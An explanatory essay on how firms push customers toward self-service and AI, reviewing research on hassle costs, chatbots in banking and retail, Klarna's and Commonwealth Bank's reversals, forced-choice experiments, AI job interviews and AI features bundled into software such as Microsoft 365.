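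Their main result is that a firm can make more profit with this structure than without it. Customers with smaller complaints drop out because the extra money isn't worth the trouble, and so do some people with false claims. In an earlier version, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), the structure raises profit only if customers' hassle costs are high enough, and firms give first-level agents more authority when the product is expensive.

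A much simpler example, with invented numbers that do not come from Dukes and Zhu, shows the mechanism. Suppose a firm owes 1,000 callers $30 each. Persisting through the phone system costs each caller something in time and annoyance, and these costs are spread evenly from $0 to $50. Callers persist only if their own cost is below $30, so the share who persist is 30/50, or 60%:

- 600 callers persist, and the firm pays them 600 × $30 = $18,000.
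- 400 callers give up, and the firm keeps 400 × $30 = $12,000.

Without the hassle, the firm would have paid $30,000. The hassle saves it $12,000 but leaves customers $21,000 worse off. They lose that $12,000, and the 600 who persisted also spent an average of $15 worth of effort each, or $9,000 in total, which the firm doesn't gain.

Whether the method works depends on the size of the debt and the cost of persisting. If persisting never costs a caller more than the $30 owed, every caller persists and the firm saves nothing, which illustrates Dukes's condition. If the costs range up to $100, only 300 callers persist and the firm pays $9,000. If the firm owes each caller $60 and the highest cost is still $50, all of them persist. Hassle therefore works best on small debts, such as a wrong fee or a missing refund.

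If hassle makes the 400 callers in the example give up inside the automated system, their calls raise its containment rate. A manager could report them as a success without knowing that the firm owed them money.

An hour on hold is harder on an employee who can't make personal calls at work than on someone who is at home. Dukes and Zhu cite studies and surveys suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may find dealing with customer service more burdensome, so these groups would receive less compensation on average, even if the firm applied the same rules to everyone.

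The biggest limit on the strategy is that customers can leave. In the invented example, if each customer is worth $60 in future profit, the firm loses money once more than 200 of the 1,000 leave over how it treated them. Zhu told the University of Minnesota that firms that depend on long-term customers tend to use fewer tiers and probably charge higher prices to cover the cost. In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* (2026), Cory Doctorow, a writer and technology activist, calls customer service at most large firms a war of attrition, but he agrees that this approach saves money only where customers can't easily switch. That fits the survey results in Dukes and Zhu's account, where respondents were most frustrated with airlines and with internet, cable and phone companies.

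Behavioural scientists call this kind of friction sludge. The economist Richard Thaler popularised the term in 2018 as the opposite of a nudge, which makes a good choice easier. Sludge makes it harder for people to get something they want or have a right to. The term is broader than obstruction because a badly designed form can be sludge even if nobody meant to put people off. Some friction is useful. A shop that asks customers to bring in a broken laptop before it refunds them makes honest customers travel, but it also stops people from claiming refunds for laptops that work.

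Dukes and Zhu show that hassle can be profitable and that tiers are common, but not how many firms set up tiers to profit from hassle. Firms also have an innocent reason to use tiers, since simple questions don't need an expensive specialist. TechTarget, a technology publisher, describes tiers as a way to handle more requests without hiring at the same rate, and it counts self-service as "Tier 0", below the first human agent.

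### What chatbots changed and what they left alone

Many early customer service chatbots were phone menus in text form. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) describes the simplest ones, which offer buttons that lead users through a fixed set of questions. Rule-based chatbots instead search a customer's message for keywords and pick a reply from a database. Generative chatbots use large language models to compose a new reply each time.

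By 2022 all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and about 98 million people had used one, according to the CFPB's 2023 report. Banks have legal duties to investigate disputes, but the report found that their chatbots could miss a dispute if the customer didn't use the right words. One customer spoke to three chat agents about the same disputed payment. The first two promised to open a case, but none had appeared a week and a half later. Another customer couldn't get past a virtual assistant to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, and expected a late fee.

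The CFPB also cites a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a human afterwards. That figure applies to the chatbots of 2022, most of which followed simple rules. The saving of $0.70 per conversation that the CFPB reports is a forecast Juniper Research published in 2017, not a measurement of what banks saved.

In August 2024 the White House promised that the CFPB would start writing a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button. The agency never proposed one, according to *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026).

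Language models removed one obstacle by letting customers describe a problem without guessing the right words. They can also ask follow-up questions and work out who should handle the problem. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested a language-model agent that questions distressed customers and sends them to the right team. In invented test cases, it classified problems up to 30.6% more accurately than the older system. More than 90% of its handovers were correct, and it caught more than 90% of the cases that needed one. If a firm also connects the model to its internal systems, the chatbot can change an order or issue a refund instead of explaining how to ask for one.

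But the firm still chooses how much the chatbot may pay out and how many employees are available behind it. A chatbot that explains the refund policy perfectly but can't give a refund is in the same position as the first-level agents in the Indian call centre. Language models can make this worse. A rule-based chatbot soon starts repeating itself, while a language model can keep producing new and plausible replies, so a customer may take much longer to realise that the chatbot won't solve the problem.

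Some generative chatbots still repeat themselves. In July 2026 hackers emptied Amy Pollick's account at PayPal, the online payments company, and its generative AI assistant offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and the assistant repeated the offer. Elliott reports that this happened four times without connecting her to anyone. The assistant was right to offer a person, but the transfer failed, and a more capable model would not necessarily have fixed that.

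Firms also have less financial reason to cut an unhelpful chatbot conversation short. Dada and colleagues interviewed staff at BlackBeltHelp, which runs help desks for universities, and learned that clients pay a fixed sum to develop a chatbot that can then handle a practically unlimited number of conversations. Unlike an employee, a chatbot can spend ten more minutes with one customer without keeping others waiting.

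Dada and colleagues nevertheless find that adding a chatbot can improve service. In some of their numerical examples, the firm keeps its employees and has them help customers more thoroughly. However, they assume that customers know how well each channel performs and choose between them. Bank customers rarely know this in advance.

### How well AI support works

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described AI customer support to Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair for supervision. He said an AI could answer the phone with no menu and no transfers, and do everything a human agent could. "It does not make mistakes," he said. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes these remarks in its analysis of a bill on access to human agents and replies that customers don't seem to agree.

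The surveys that the California committees cite support that reply. In 2024 research by the polling firm Ipsos, 35% of people said that chatbots solved their problems effectively, and 88% preferred to talk to a human. But these surveys predate the best current models, and people may have been judging the button menus they remembered.

Firms' own figures look much better. Rolf Njor Jensen, chief technology officer of the Nordic bank Lunar, says in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) that 80% of customer sessions end without going to a human. Of those, he says, 70% get the top satisfaction rating, a higher share than when people answered everything.

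The comparison isn't quite fair to the employees, because they used to answer the difficult questions too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one question in five was hard, and that employees got top ratings on 75% of easy questions and 25% of hard ones, or 65% overall. A chatbot that answered only easy questions and got top ratings on 70% of them would have a higher overall score, even though it did worse than the employees on easy questions.

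Alibaba's experiment avoids this problem by comparing AI and human service on the same kinds of question. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works for Alibaba, studied 647 customer service workers on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled standard questions, about 6% of chats. The other workers answered these questions themselves.

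With the AI agent, the standard chats were 16.8% shorter and customers were no more likely to come back about the same problem. But ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The AI agent finished only 35% of its chats alone, even though Alibaba had given it the easier questions. A worker took over the rest, either because monitoring software raised an alert or because the worker chose to step in. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from the start:

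| What happened in the AI chat | Share of AI chats | Length | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Software flagged a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The worker stepped in without an alert | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
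| Software flagged an upset customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

Customers whose chats the AI finished alone seem to have had their problems solved about as often as customers served by a human, and much faster, but they gave lower ratings. Wang and colleagues think the ratings were probably lower because of how the AI communicated. A firm that measured success by containment rate would count all of these chats as successes.

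The worst results came when a worker took over only after the customer was upset. Workers sent fewer messages in these chats and made less effort to find a solution, perhaps because they thought they could no longer fix the conversation. Part of the gap may also exist because the software picked out these customers for being unhappy, while the human-only chats in the comparison were not selected that way.

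Workers who supervised the AI agent had more attention for their other chats, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. Across all chats, service became 3.2% faster with no significant change in ratings.

The experiment is more than two years old, and AI agents have improved greatly since then. Lunar's figures suggest that they now finish far more conversations without a person. But a fifth of Lunar's sessions still go to a person, and Commonwealth Bank deliberately sends customers who seem vulnerable to a specialist. Altman's claim that there are no transfers was not true of either bank in 2026, though AI can answer a large share of routine questions quickly.

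AI can also speed up service without replacing the person. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, advisers used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens to give a customer a discount code, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Now they type a request to an AI tool, and L'Oréal's tools have cut the time spent on each case by 64%. Whether customers also wait less depends on how many advisers the company keeps.

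### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank bring people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became a well-known example of AI replacing customer service staff. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and cut the average time to solve a problem from 11 minutes to under two.

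In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. The problem had not shown up in the first month's figures, probably because they mainly measured volume and speed. Alibaba's chats also became faster, but customers rated them lower.

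Chum (2026) writes in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* that Klarna found it needed experts for complicated cases. The headline translates as "Klarna dismissed 700 employees", but the number was originally Klarna's estimate of how much work its AI assistant did.

Klarna is still building AI products. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys products for customers, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

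Commonwealth Bank's attempt to replace 45 customer service workers with a voice bot failed faster. The bank said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. Even the bank's figure is less than 1% of its calls, since its contact centre takes about 50,000 a day, according to Tarre.

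The bank has kept automating since it reversed the cuts. Its executives say the messaging platform it built with Microsoft could later include voice bots. When the platform transfers a customer to a specialist, it passes on the conversation so far, and an AI assistant summarises it and suggests replies. This is closer to a warm transfer than most chatbots provide.

The bank is still cutting jobs. According to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), the union had counted more than 1,000 cuts that year by September, while the bank said that over 500 of those affected had moved to other roles. Many of these cuts were in technology teams, so they don't show that the bank has gone back to replacing the people who answer its phones.

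## What do people do when the alternative is removed, and when it is kept?

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank changed several things at once when they brought in AI, so we can't tell from their experience how customers react to losing only the human option. Experiments can isolate that reaction better, because researchers can take a choice away from one group, leave it with another and keep everything else the same.

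### Closing the ticket counter

Dutch Railways no longer had full service at its smaller stations, where passengers could buy tickets only from a machine. Reinders, Dabholkar and Frambach (2011) worked with the company to study how this affected customers. For *De invloed van gedwongen gebruik van technology-based self-service* ("The influence of forced use of technology-based self-service"), they approached 4,000 customers and received 1,150 usable questionnaires.

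Each customer read a short description of buying a train ticket or looking up travel information. Some descriptions offered only a machine or only a website. Others offered a choice between two channels, or a free choice among machine, website and counter. The customers then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. These are the averages for buying a ticket:

| | One self-service channel | Choice of two channels | Choice of all three |
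|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to using self-service | 2.67 | 3.55 | 3.78 |
| Attitude to the railway | 3.14 | 4.36 | 5.04 |
| Would speak well of the railway | 3.12 | 4.20 | 4.98 |
| Would switch to other transport | 3.99 | 2.59 | 2.52 |

Customers' attitudes worsened most when they lost the last alternative. Customers with one channel rated both self-service and the railway about 0.9 standard deviations lower than customers with two, a large effect by social science conventions. A third channel further improved people's opinion of the railway but barely changed their attitude to self-service or their wish to travel some other way. The results for travel information followed the same pattern, though the wish to travel some other way rose less.

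Customers who could choose between a machine and a website were about as content as those whose options included the counter. People buying a train ticket seem to have minded having only one option more than having no employee to serve them. That may not hold for harder tasks. Reinders and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experienced internet users strongly preferred an employee for mortgages and investments.

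They also tested a human fallback. Some of the customers who had to use one channel read that they could turn to an employee, and others read that they couldn't. The fallback raised the average attitude to the railway from 2.66 to 3.73, which closed about 63% of the gap with customers who had two channels (4.36). It closed 38% of the gap in attitudes to the machines and websites themselves. For travel information, it closed 53% and 42% of these gaps, respectively.

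Judging by the averages in the railway experiment, a firm that closes a counter and adds a help button gets back roughly half of the goodwill it lost. *Consequences of Forcing Consumers to Use Technology-Based Self-Service*, an English article on the experiment, overstates this result when it says that a fallback "offsets" the negative consequences.

### A discount and a charge of the same size

A closed counter can cause resentment that psychologists call reactance, the unpleasant urge to resist when someone takes away a freedom or threatens to. According to the theory, which dates from the 1960s, people may react this way even when they had no particular wish to use the option they lost.

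Trampe, Konuş and Verhoef (2014), in *Customer Responses to Channel Migration Strategies Toward the E-channel*, measured reactance in 318 Dutch bank customers, with funding from a research centre at the University of Groningen. The customers imagined that they had been using a free 24-hour phone line and then received a letter from their bank about a new online chat service. Bank employees would answer the chats, so the study concerns a push to a new channel, not to a machine.

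The letter came in four versions. Customers then rated twelve statements, such as "The letter from my bank made me feel annoyed", and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7:

| What the bank did | Average reactance |
|---|---|
| Added the chat and kept the phone line | 3.30 |
| Gave customers who registered for the chat €10 off their account costs | 3.78 |
| Charged customers €10 to go on using the phone line | 5.21 |
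| Closed the phone line | 5.60 |

Customers who could still phone the bank for €10 were about as annoyed as those who couldn't phone it at all, and the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The discount, also €10, provoked far less resentment. This fits the different receptions of First Chicago's teller fee and Citicorp's cheaper electronic banking. It also suggests that petrol stations were wise to present self-service as a saving.

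Closing the phone line annoyed even customers who usually contacted their bank online. Their annoyance scored 5.02 when the bank closed the line and 3.70 when it kept it, although the closure didn't require them to change their usual habits. For customers who usually phoned, the scores were 5.91 and 3.12. Each group had only 14 to 29 people, but the result makes sense. Someone who does all their banking online may still count on the phone for when a payment goes missing, and a firm that looks only at usage would miss this.

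Trampe and colleagues found that customers who felt little loyalty to their bank reacted worst to the charge, scoring 6.08. But the researchers asked about loyalty after people had read the letter, and an irritating letter may make people feel less loyal.

### From imagined closures to real ones

Both Dutch experiments asked people to imagine a situation and say how they felt or what they would do. People are poor judges of what they would do, as the gap between threats to leave over teller fees and First Chicago's reported losses suggested. A train passenger who says she would switch to other transport may have no car and no bus. Her answer is good evidence that she is annoyed, but much weaker evidence that she will stop taking the train.

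*Attitudes to forced adoption of new technologies in public transportation services* (Cserdi and Kenesei, 2021) reports a survey about a real closure, in which a public transport company shut its ticket counters and left passengers with vending machines. People accepted forced use more readily if they thought the machines worked well and were easy to use, and those who accepted it were more satisfied with the company. More surprisingly, people with a greater need for human interaction were also more accepting. The railway experiment described the machines only in outline, so it couldn't measure how their quality affected people's reactions.

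A survey about new ticket machines taken after the ticket counter has closed leaves out passengers who gave up travelling. Passengers may also come to accept a change partly because they don't expect it to be reversed.

Attitudes do predict behaviour in some settings. Weijters, Rangarajan and colleagues (2007) combined a survey of shoppers with observation in the shop, and found that shoppers' attitude to a self-service technology predicted whether they used it. That attitude depended on how useful, easy, reliable and enjoyable they found the technology. The link is probably strongest where people can act on their attitude, as when a shopper who dislikes the scanner can go to a cashier. Passengers who dislike a ticket machine still have to use it if there is no other way to buy a ticket.

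The experiments on supermarket loyalty need careful reading too. *Feeling rewarded and entitled to be served* (Nusrat and Huang, 2024) reported greater loyalty with staffed tills than with self-checkout, and Drexel University's *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?* explains how the researchers tested this. In one of the five studies, people recalled their latest shopping trip and said which checkout they had used. They had presumably chosen the checkout themselves, so people who already liked the store may have been more willing to queue for a cashier. Three other studies avoided this problem by asking people to imagine using one kind of checkout or the other, but nobody in them actually scanned or bagged anything. The effect appeared mainly for baskets of more than 15 items.

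In the last study, people read either a passage about trees or one about how rewarding it can be to finish a demanding task oneself. Within five days they shopped at a real store, uploaded the receipt and answered questions about loyalty. Among those who had read about rewarding effort, self-checkout users felt about as loyal as people who had used a cashier. Huang suggests that stores encourage shoppers to think this way. That would cost a store much less than a discount, but customers would still do the same amount of work.

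None of the five studies tested closing the staffed tills. They compare two kinds of checkout, and having no choice between them might have a larger effect.

### Job applicants who could choose an AI interviewer

Much better evidence on free choice comes from an experiment in the Philippines with real jobs at stake. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires call-centre staff for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications among three groups. Human recruiters interviewed the first group, an AI voice agent interviewed the second, and the 13,396 applicants in the third could choose between the two.

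The AI told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI. It also told them that a human recruiter would review the interview and decide whom to hire, as recruiters did in all three groups. The interviews covered the same topics, from commuting to career goals.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. The share was 82% among people who had applied online and 69% among people who had walked into a recruitment office. In contrast, most people in the Ipsos poll quoted to California's legislators preferred a human.

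Convenience probably explains part of the difference, because the AI could interview people whenever they liked, including straight after the invitation, while interviews with a recruiter had to be scheduled. The company also nudged people who didn't reply to the invitation by having the AI phone them, explain how it worked and ask them to choose. Neither convenience nor the phone calls fully explain the result in the recruitment offices, where human recruiters asked applicants which they wanted and more than two-thirds still chose the AI. Chicago Booth, Jabarian's business school, adds that applicants may have seen the AI as fairer or more consistent.

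Their experience gave them little reason for regret. The table compares applicants who had no choice of interviewer:

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Accepted the offer they received | 93.64% | 92.14% |
| Would recommend the company (1 to 10) | 8.84 | 8.97 |
| Felt discriminated against because of gender | 5.98% | 3.30% |

The differences in accepted offers and recommendations could be due to chance, but applicants found the AI less natural to talk to. The last two rows come from a survey completed by only 14% of those invited, and few respondents reported any discrimination.

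People didn't have to think well of AI to choose it. Among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% had freely chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected it to help them. An employer would be wrong to count the first group as supporters of AI.

The group that had to talk to the AI shows what happens when the alternative disappears. Only 5% of its applicants ended the interview because they were unwilling to speak to an AI. Yet when applicants could choose, about 22% chose a person. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike, so roughly 22% of the applicants who got the AI would have preferred a human, and about three-quarters of those went ahead anyway:

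(22 − 5) ÷ 22 ≈ 77%

This is a rough estimate, because it leaves out people who never answered the AI's call. But hanging up meant losing the chance of a job, and most people won't give that up to express a preference. A company that counted only refusals would have found that one applicant in twenty objected, when about one in five would have chosen differently.

Far fewer people complete an AI interview when it adds work than when it replaces a conversation. *Better Together* (2025) describes a hiring process in which employers invited applicants to an extra AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes, and about 25% completed it. The low figure could reflect dislike of AI, reluctance to spend 40 minutes on one application, or both, and those who finished may have wanted the job more.

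Choosing can also have a cost. In Jabarian and Henkel's data, applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on the company's tests, scoring 3.14 out of 6 for language against 3.37 for those who chose a person. An employer could notice this and treat the choice itself as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model of this problem by Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi, which they built with data from the same company:

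- If the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain from having it and the employer hires more poor matches.
- If the employer uses the choice as information and applicants don't know, strong applicants gain and weak ones lose.
- If everyone knows, strong applicants and the employer gain slightly, and weak applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

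A choice between a person and a machine therefore helps everyone only if the firm doesn't hold the answer against them.

The experiment has an unusually strong design but a narrow setting. Most applicants were in their twenties, and many had already worked in customer service. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and the recruitment company had no part in the analysis. Their funders included a Google Cloud research programme, and after the study Jabarian took an unpaid post as chief AI economist at the recruitment company. Of the professional recruiters who answered a survey, 61% had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality.

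### Why customers avoid a chatbot that could save them time

Unlike an AI interviewer, which finishes the interview, a customer service chatbot may fail and pass the customer to an employee. This possibility puts people off using the chatbot even when it would be faster on average. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) tested this in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* with choices that affected how much time people actually spent.

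Participants chose between two channels. In the live-agent channel they waited in a queue, and then the agent always solved the problem. In the chatbot channel they started at once, but if the chatbot failed they had to queue for an agent as well. Suppose each stage takes 20 seconds. The live agent always takes 40 seconds. The chatbot takes 20 seconds if it succeeds and 60 if it fails, so the average depends on its success rate:

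- At 50%: (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 60) = 40 seconds, the same as the agent.
- At 75%: (0.75 × 20) + (0.25 × 60) = 30 seconds, which is faster than the agent.

Each participant made 33 such choices, with different success rates and waiting times. The researchers then picked three at random and had the participant sit through them before receiving a fixed payment. Anyone who wanted to leave quickly had a reason to choose the faster channel.

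When the chatbot was faster on average, the share of people who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than it would have been if everyone had cared only about saving time. Kagan and colleagues then examined parts of the situation separately to find out why.

The researchers first removed the labels, so participants chose between two unnamed processes. They also removed the risk, so the two-stage process always took a known time. People should then have chosen the two-stage process in 5.5 of every 11 decisions, but they chose it in about 4.4. They disliked being transferred, even when it took no extra time and no machine was involved. Restoring the uncertainty made people choose the two-stage process even less often. Restoring the words "chatbot" and "live agent" reduced use by a further 10 points at most, and the effect was statistically clear only when the waits were longer.

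The chatbot label made no apparent difference when the two channels worked equally well. After trying both, 57 of 113 people chose a chatbot over a live agent in one preliminary test, and 51 of 100 did in another. Participants seem to have avoided chatbots largely because chatbots tend to hand people over to a live agent. This also fits the behaviour of the Filipino applicants, whose AI interviewer needed no handover and had no queue.

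People's memories of customer service gave them good reason to be wary of chatbots. In a survey of 400 people by the same researchers, 77% to 79% of chatbot users recalled waiting less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who dealt with a live agent. But respondents said chatbots had solved only 34% to 42% of their problems, compared with 79% to 87% for agents. A question like Ipsos's, about whether people would rather talk to a human, leaves out the wait, so it can't show how many would give up talking to a human to avoid waiting.

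The experiments used waits of about a minute, far shorter than many real ones, and a fixed payment instead of a missing refund. Doubling the waits made people less willing to try the chatbot. The published version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, also reports that people used chatbots less when the experiment made the difference between human and machine more realistic. In one test, research assistants played the live agents in a real chat.

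Firms could raise chatbot use without closing other channels. When researchers showed people the average total time for each channel, the share choosing the chatbot rose by up to 20 percentage points for longer waits. For shorter waits, more people chose a chatbot that admitted it couldn't solve a problem than one that always gave an answer, right or wrong.

Better access to employees had an even larger effect. Kagan and colleagues used the choices to simulate a help desk that gave customers a 10% shorter wait for an agent if the chatbot had failed them. More customers were willing to start with the chatbot, and the help desk could cut its staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7%. A firm that hides its employees to keep people in the chatbot may therefore be giving customers a reason not to start with the chatbot at all. The saving is simulated and no firm has confirmed it, but the result goes against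 the assumption that easy access to a person must reduce the use of a machine.

### Overriding a choice that people have already made

In most studies of forced use, the researchers don't know what each person would have chosen. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports experiments that solve this by asking first. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human listener. The researchers then gave some people the partner they had chosen and others the opposite. Each pair chatted for five minutes, and the human and the AI had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. One study used ChatGPT and another used Claude.

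*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found, according to its title, that the AI had an advantage only among people who had chosen it, so a firm can't assume that everyone else will like a chatbot as much as its volunteers do. The title also says that talking to the AI changed people's preferences even if they hadn't chosen it. Some people pushed onto a chatbot may therefore feel differently about chatbots afterwards, and their later choices will partly reflect the push.

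### What softens or worsens the reaction

A bad first experience does lasting harm to customers' willingness to use chatbots. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. Gartner sells research and advice to companies, including their customer service departments, and these clients want to increase chatbot use. It therefore had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, though it does sell advice on solving it. The survey also recorded what customers said they would do, which may differ from what they do. If a bank's only quick channel is its chatbot, many of the other 73% will use it again, and the bank's figures will show them as returning users.

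Past experience with machines makes people slightly more receptive to them. Railway customers who had used more kinds of self-service rated the new one about 0.2 points higher on the seven-point scale, but their experience made no difference to how they judged the railway for giving them no choice. In the chatbot experiments, people who had used chatbots before chose them between 13% and 26% more often than people who hadn't. Part of that gap may exist because people who dislike chatbots avoid using them.

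Customers also care about why a firm is pushing them. Kagan and colleagues cite experiments by Castelo and others (2023), in which customers disliked service bots because they thought the firm was saving money at their expense. White, Breazeale and Collier (2012), in *The Effects of Perceived Fairness on Customer Responses*, studied stores that steer shoppers towards self-service without requiring it. Shoppers' views of how fair the policy was influenced whether they meant to keep shopping there, how much they expected to spend and whether they would complain to others. This was true whether or not they used the machines, so a store can't assume that everyone who uses self-checkout thinks the policy is fair.

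Job seekers show a similar pattern. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,919 people judged descriptions of hiring processes. The AI made the decision alone in about a third of the descriptions, and a human decided in the rest. The more people accepted that an employer had the right to hire in the way described, the less inclined they were to withdraw (a correlation of −0.46). Most participants had already been evaluated by AI. But they had nothing to lose by withdrawing from an imaginary application, and only 5% of the Filipino applicants withdrew from a real one.

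A sense of control seems to connect several of these findings. Shin and Dai (2020), in *The Efficacy of Customer's Voluntary Use of Self-Service Technology (SST)*, used a survey and an experiment to study people who chose a machine over an employee. They concluded that choosing the machine made customers feel in control, which improved their experience. Customers were also more willing to try a machine after watching others use it easily, and a store can arrange that without closing a staffed till.

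Access to a person can restore some of that control even after a machine has decided. A review of AI recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), describes two studies by Zhou and others in which applicants thought more highly of an organisation if a human manager reviewed their case after an AI had rejected them. These applicants still had to go through the AI first.

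## How are AI features being pushed inside software people already use?

Since 2024, many people who open a word processor to write a letter have found an AI button beside the text, a suggestion on top of it, or a higher price on their next bill. In disputes over customer service, the customer wants something from the company, such as a missing refund, and the argument is over who should deal with it. These users hadn't asked for anything. A firm whose software runs online or updates itself can change the product for every user overnight, and most users can't go back to the old version. A bank, by contrast, has to close a branch at a particular time and place, where people can see it and protest.

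### Putting AI in front of people

In early 2024, three design researchers in France, Anaëlle Beignon, Thomas Thibault and Nolwenn Maudet, noticed AI icons appearing in the programs they used. For four months from September, they saved examples of every AI-related change they met and asked friends, colleagues and Mastodon followers to send more. They collected 90 screenshots and descriptions from 53 interfaces, all in software that had previously worked without generative AI. For *Imposing AI*, they sorted the examples by strategy and compared them with an existing catalogue of deceptive patterns.

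The simplest strategy was to make AI more prominent than everything else. Acrobat Reader, Adobe's PDF program, offered the same assistant in the left and right toolbars, the menu bar, a pop-up tip and a prompt, and whenever the user selected text.

Some apps also made AI more prominent by exempting it from their ordinary rules. On Snapchat, a conversation with a friend moves down the list if nobody writes, but the AI assistant always stayed at the top and users couldn't remove it.

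Other designs interfered with what people were already doing. In Notion, a note-taking app, pressing the space bar could open the AI assistant, while every other command needed a slash, which people rarely type by accident. A firm that counted how often users opened the assistant would also be counting accidental openings.

Default activation went further, because the feature ran before users had chosen it. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically, and users could turn the dubbing off for individual videos, but the researchers found no setting to turn it off permanently. Apps that let people refuse a feature often offered only a "maybe later" button. Firms drew much less attention to their use of data. On the social network X, users had to go through five steps to stop the company from training AI on their personal data.

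Many firms also made AI features sound appealing by marking them with a sparkle, which suggests magic, or giving them names that suggest a helpful colleague, such as Copilot or Companion. The French search engine Qwant called its AI answers "flash" answers, although they appeared long after the ordinary results. Beignon and colleagues argue that such vague promises make AI hard to criticise, because it is unclear exactly what it should do. Presenting AI as an assistant also shifts some of the blame for poor results onto users, who may think they gave it bad instructions.

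Beignon and colleagues concede that most of this is not deception in the usual sense, because people know they are using AI and don't buy anything by accident. They object that the firms arrange the screen so that people use AI more than they otherwise would, which consumes more energy and water. They see the aim as "enforced adoption", which is close to what a push policy does.

The collection shows that these designs exist, but not how common they are. The researchers gathered most of the examples from programs that they and their contacts used, largely American ones, so they give no percentages. They collected only AI features, so they can't show that firms promoted AI harder than they promote other new features, though that was their impression. They didn't ask users for their views or measure their behavior. Some screens had changed by the time they submitted the paper, and the collection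 is now about two years old.

### The plan that Microsoft left out of its emails

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that gives households Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and online storage. Home users who wanted Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, inside those programs at first had to buy a separate subscription for $20 a month. In late 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to the ordinary Personal and Family plans in six markets and raised the price of both plans. Thurrott's *Microsoft 365 Personal and Family Plans Get New Copilot Features* lists the markets as Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand.

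The rest of the world followed in January 2025. In *Copilot is now included in Microsoft 365 Personal and Family*, Microsoft (2025) wrote that most of its 84 million consumer subscribers would now have access to Copilot. The table shows what this did to some of the prices:

| Plan | Without Copilot | With Copilot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, Australia, per year | A$109 | A$159 | 46% |
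| Family, Australia, per year | A$139 | A$179 | 29% |
| Personal, UK, per year | £59.99 | £84.99 | 42% |
| Personal, US, per month | $6.99 | $9.99 | 43% |
| Family, US, per month | $9.99 | $12.99 | 30% |

On the Family plan, only the subscription owner could use Copilot, so an Australian household could pay A$40 more a year for one person's access.

Microsoft still sold the old product under the name Classic, with the same programs at the old price and without Copilot. But the two emails it sent to Australian subscribers didn't mention Classic. According to the regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), subscribers had to open the subscriptions page of their Microsoft account and select "Cancel subscription" before the next page offered them Classic.

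The ACCC gives the example of someone who bought a year of the Personal plan for A$109 in April 2024 and left automatic renewal on. Microsoft emailed this customer on 9 January 2025 about the new AI features and price, and again on 13 April to say it would charge A$159 unless the customer cancelled at least two days before the renewal on 19 April. A customer who did nothing paid A$50 more. A customer who disliked the increase but needed Word for work probably paid it too, because the emails made cancelling look like the only alternative.

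Microsoft steered customers with the bundle's price, made the more expensive plan the default through automatic renewal, and used the cancellation page to make the cheaper Classic plan harder to reach. It didn't sell Classic to new customers at all. It did add settings for switching Copilot off inside the programs, but customers who did so still paid for Copilot if they stayed on the new plan.

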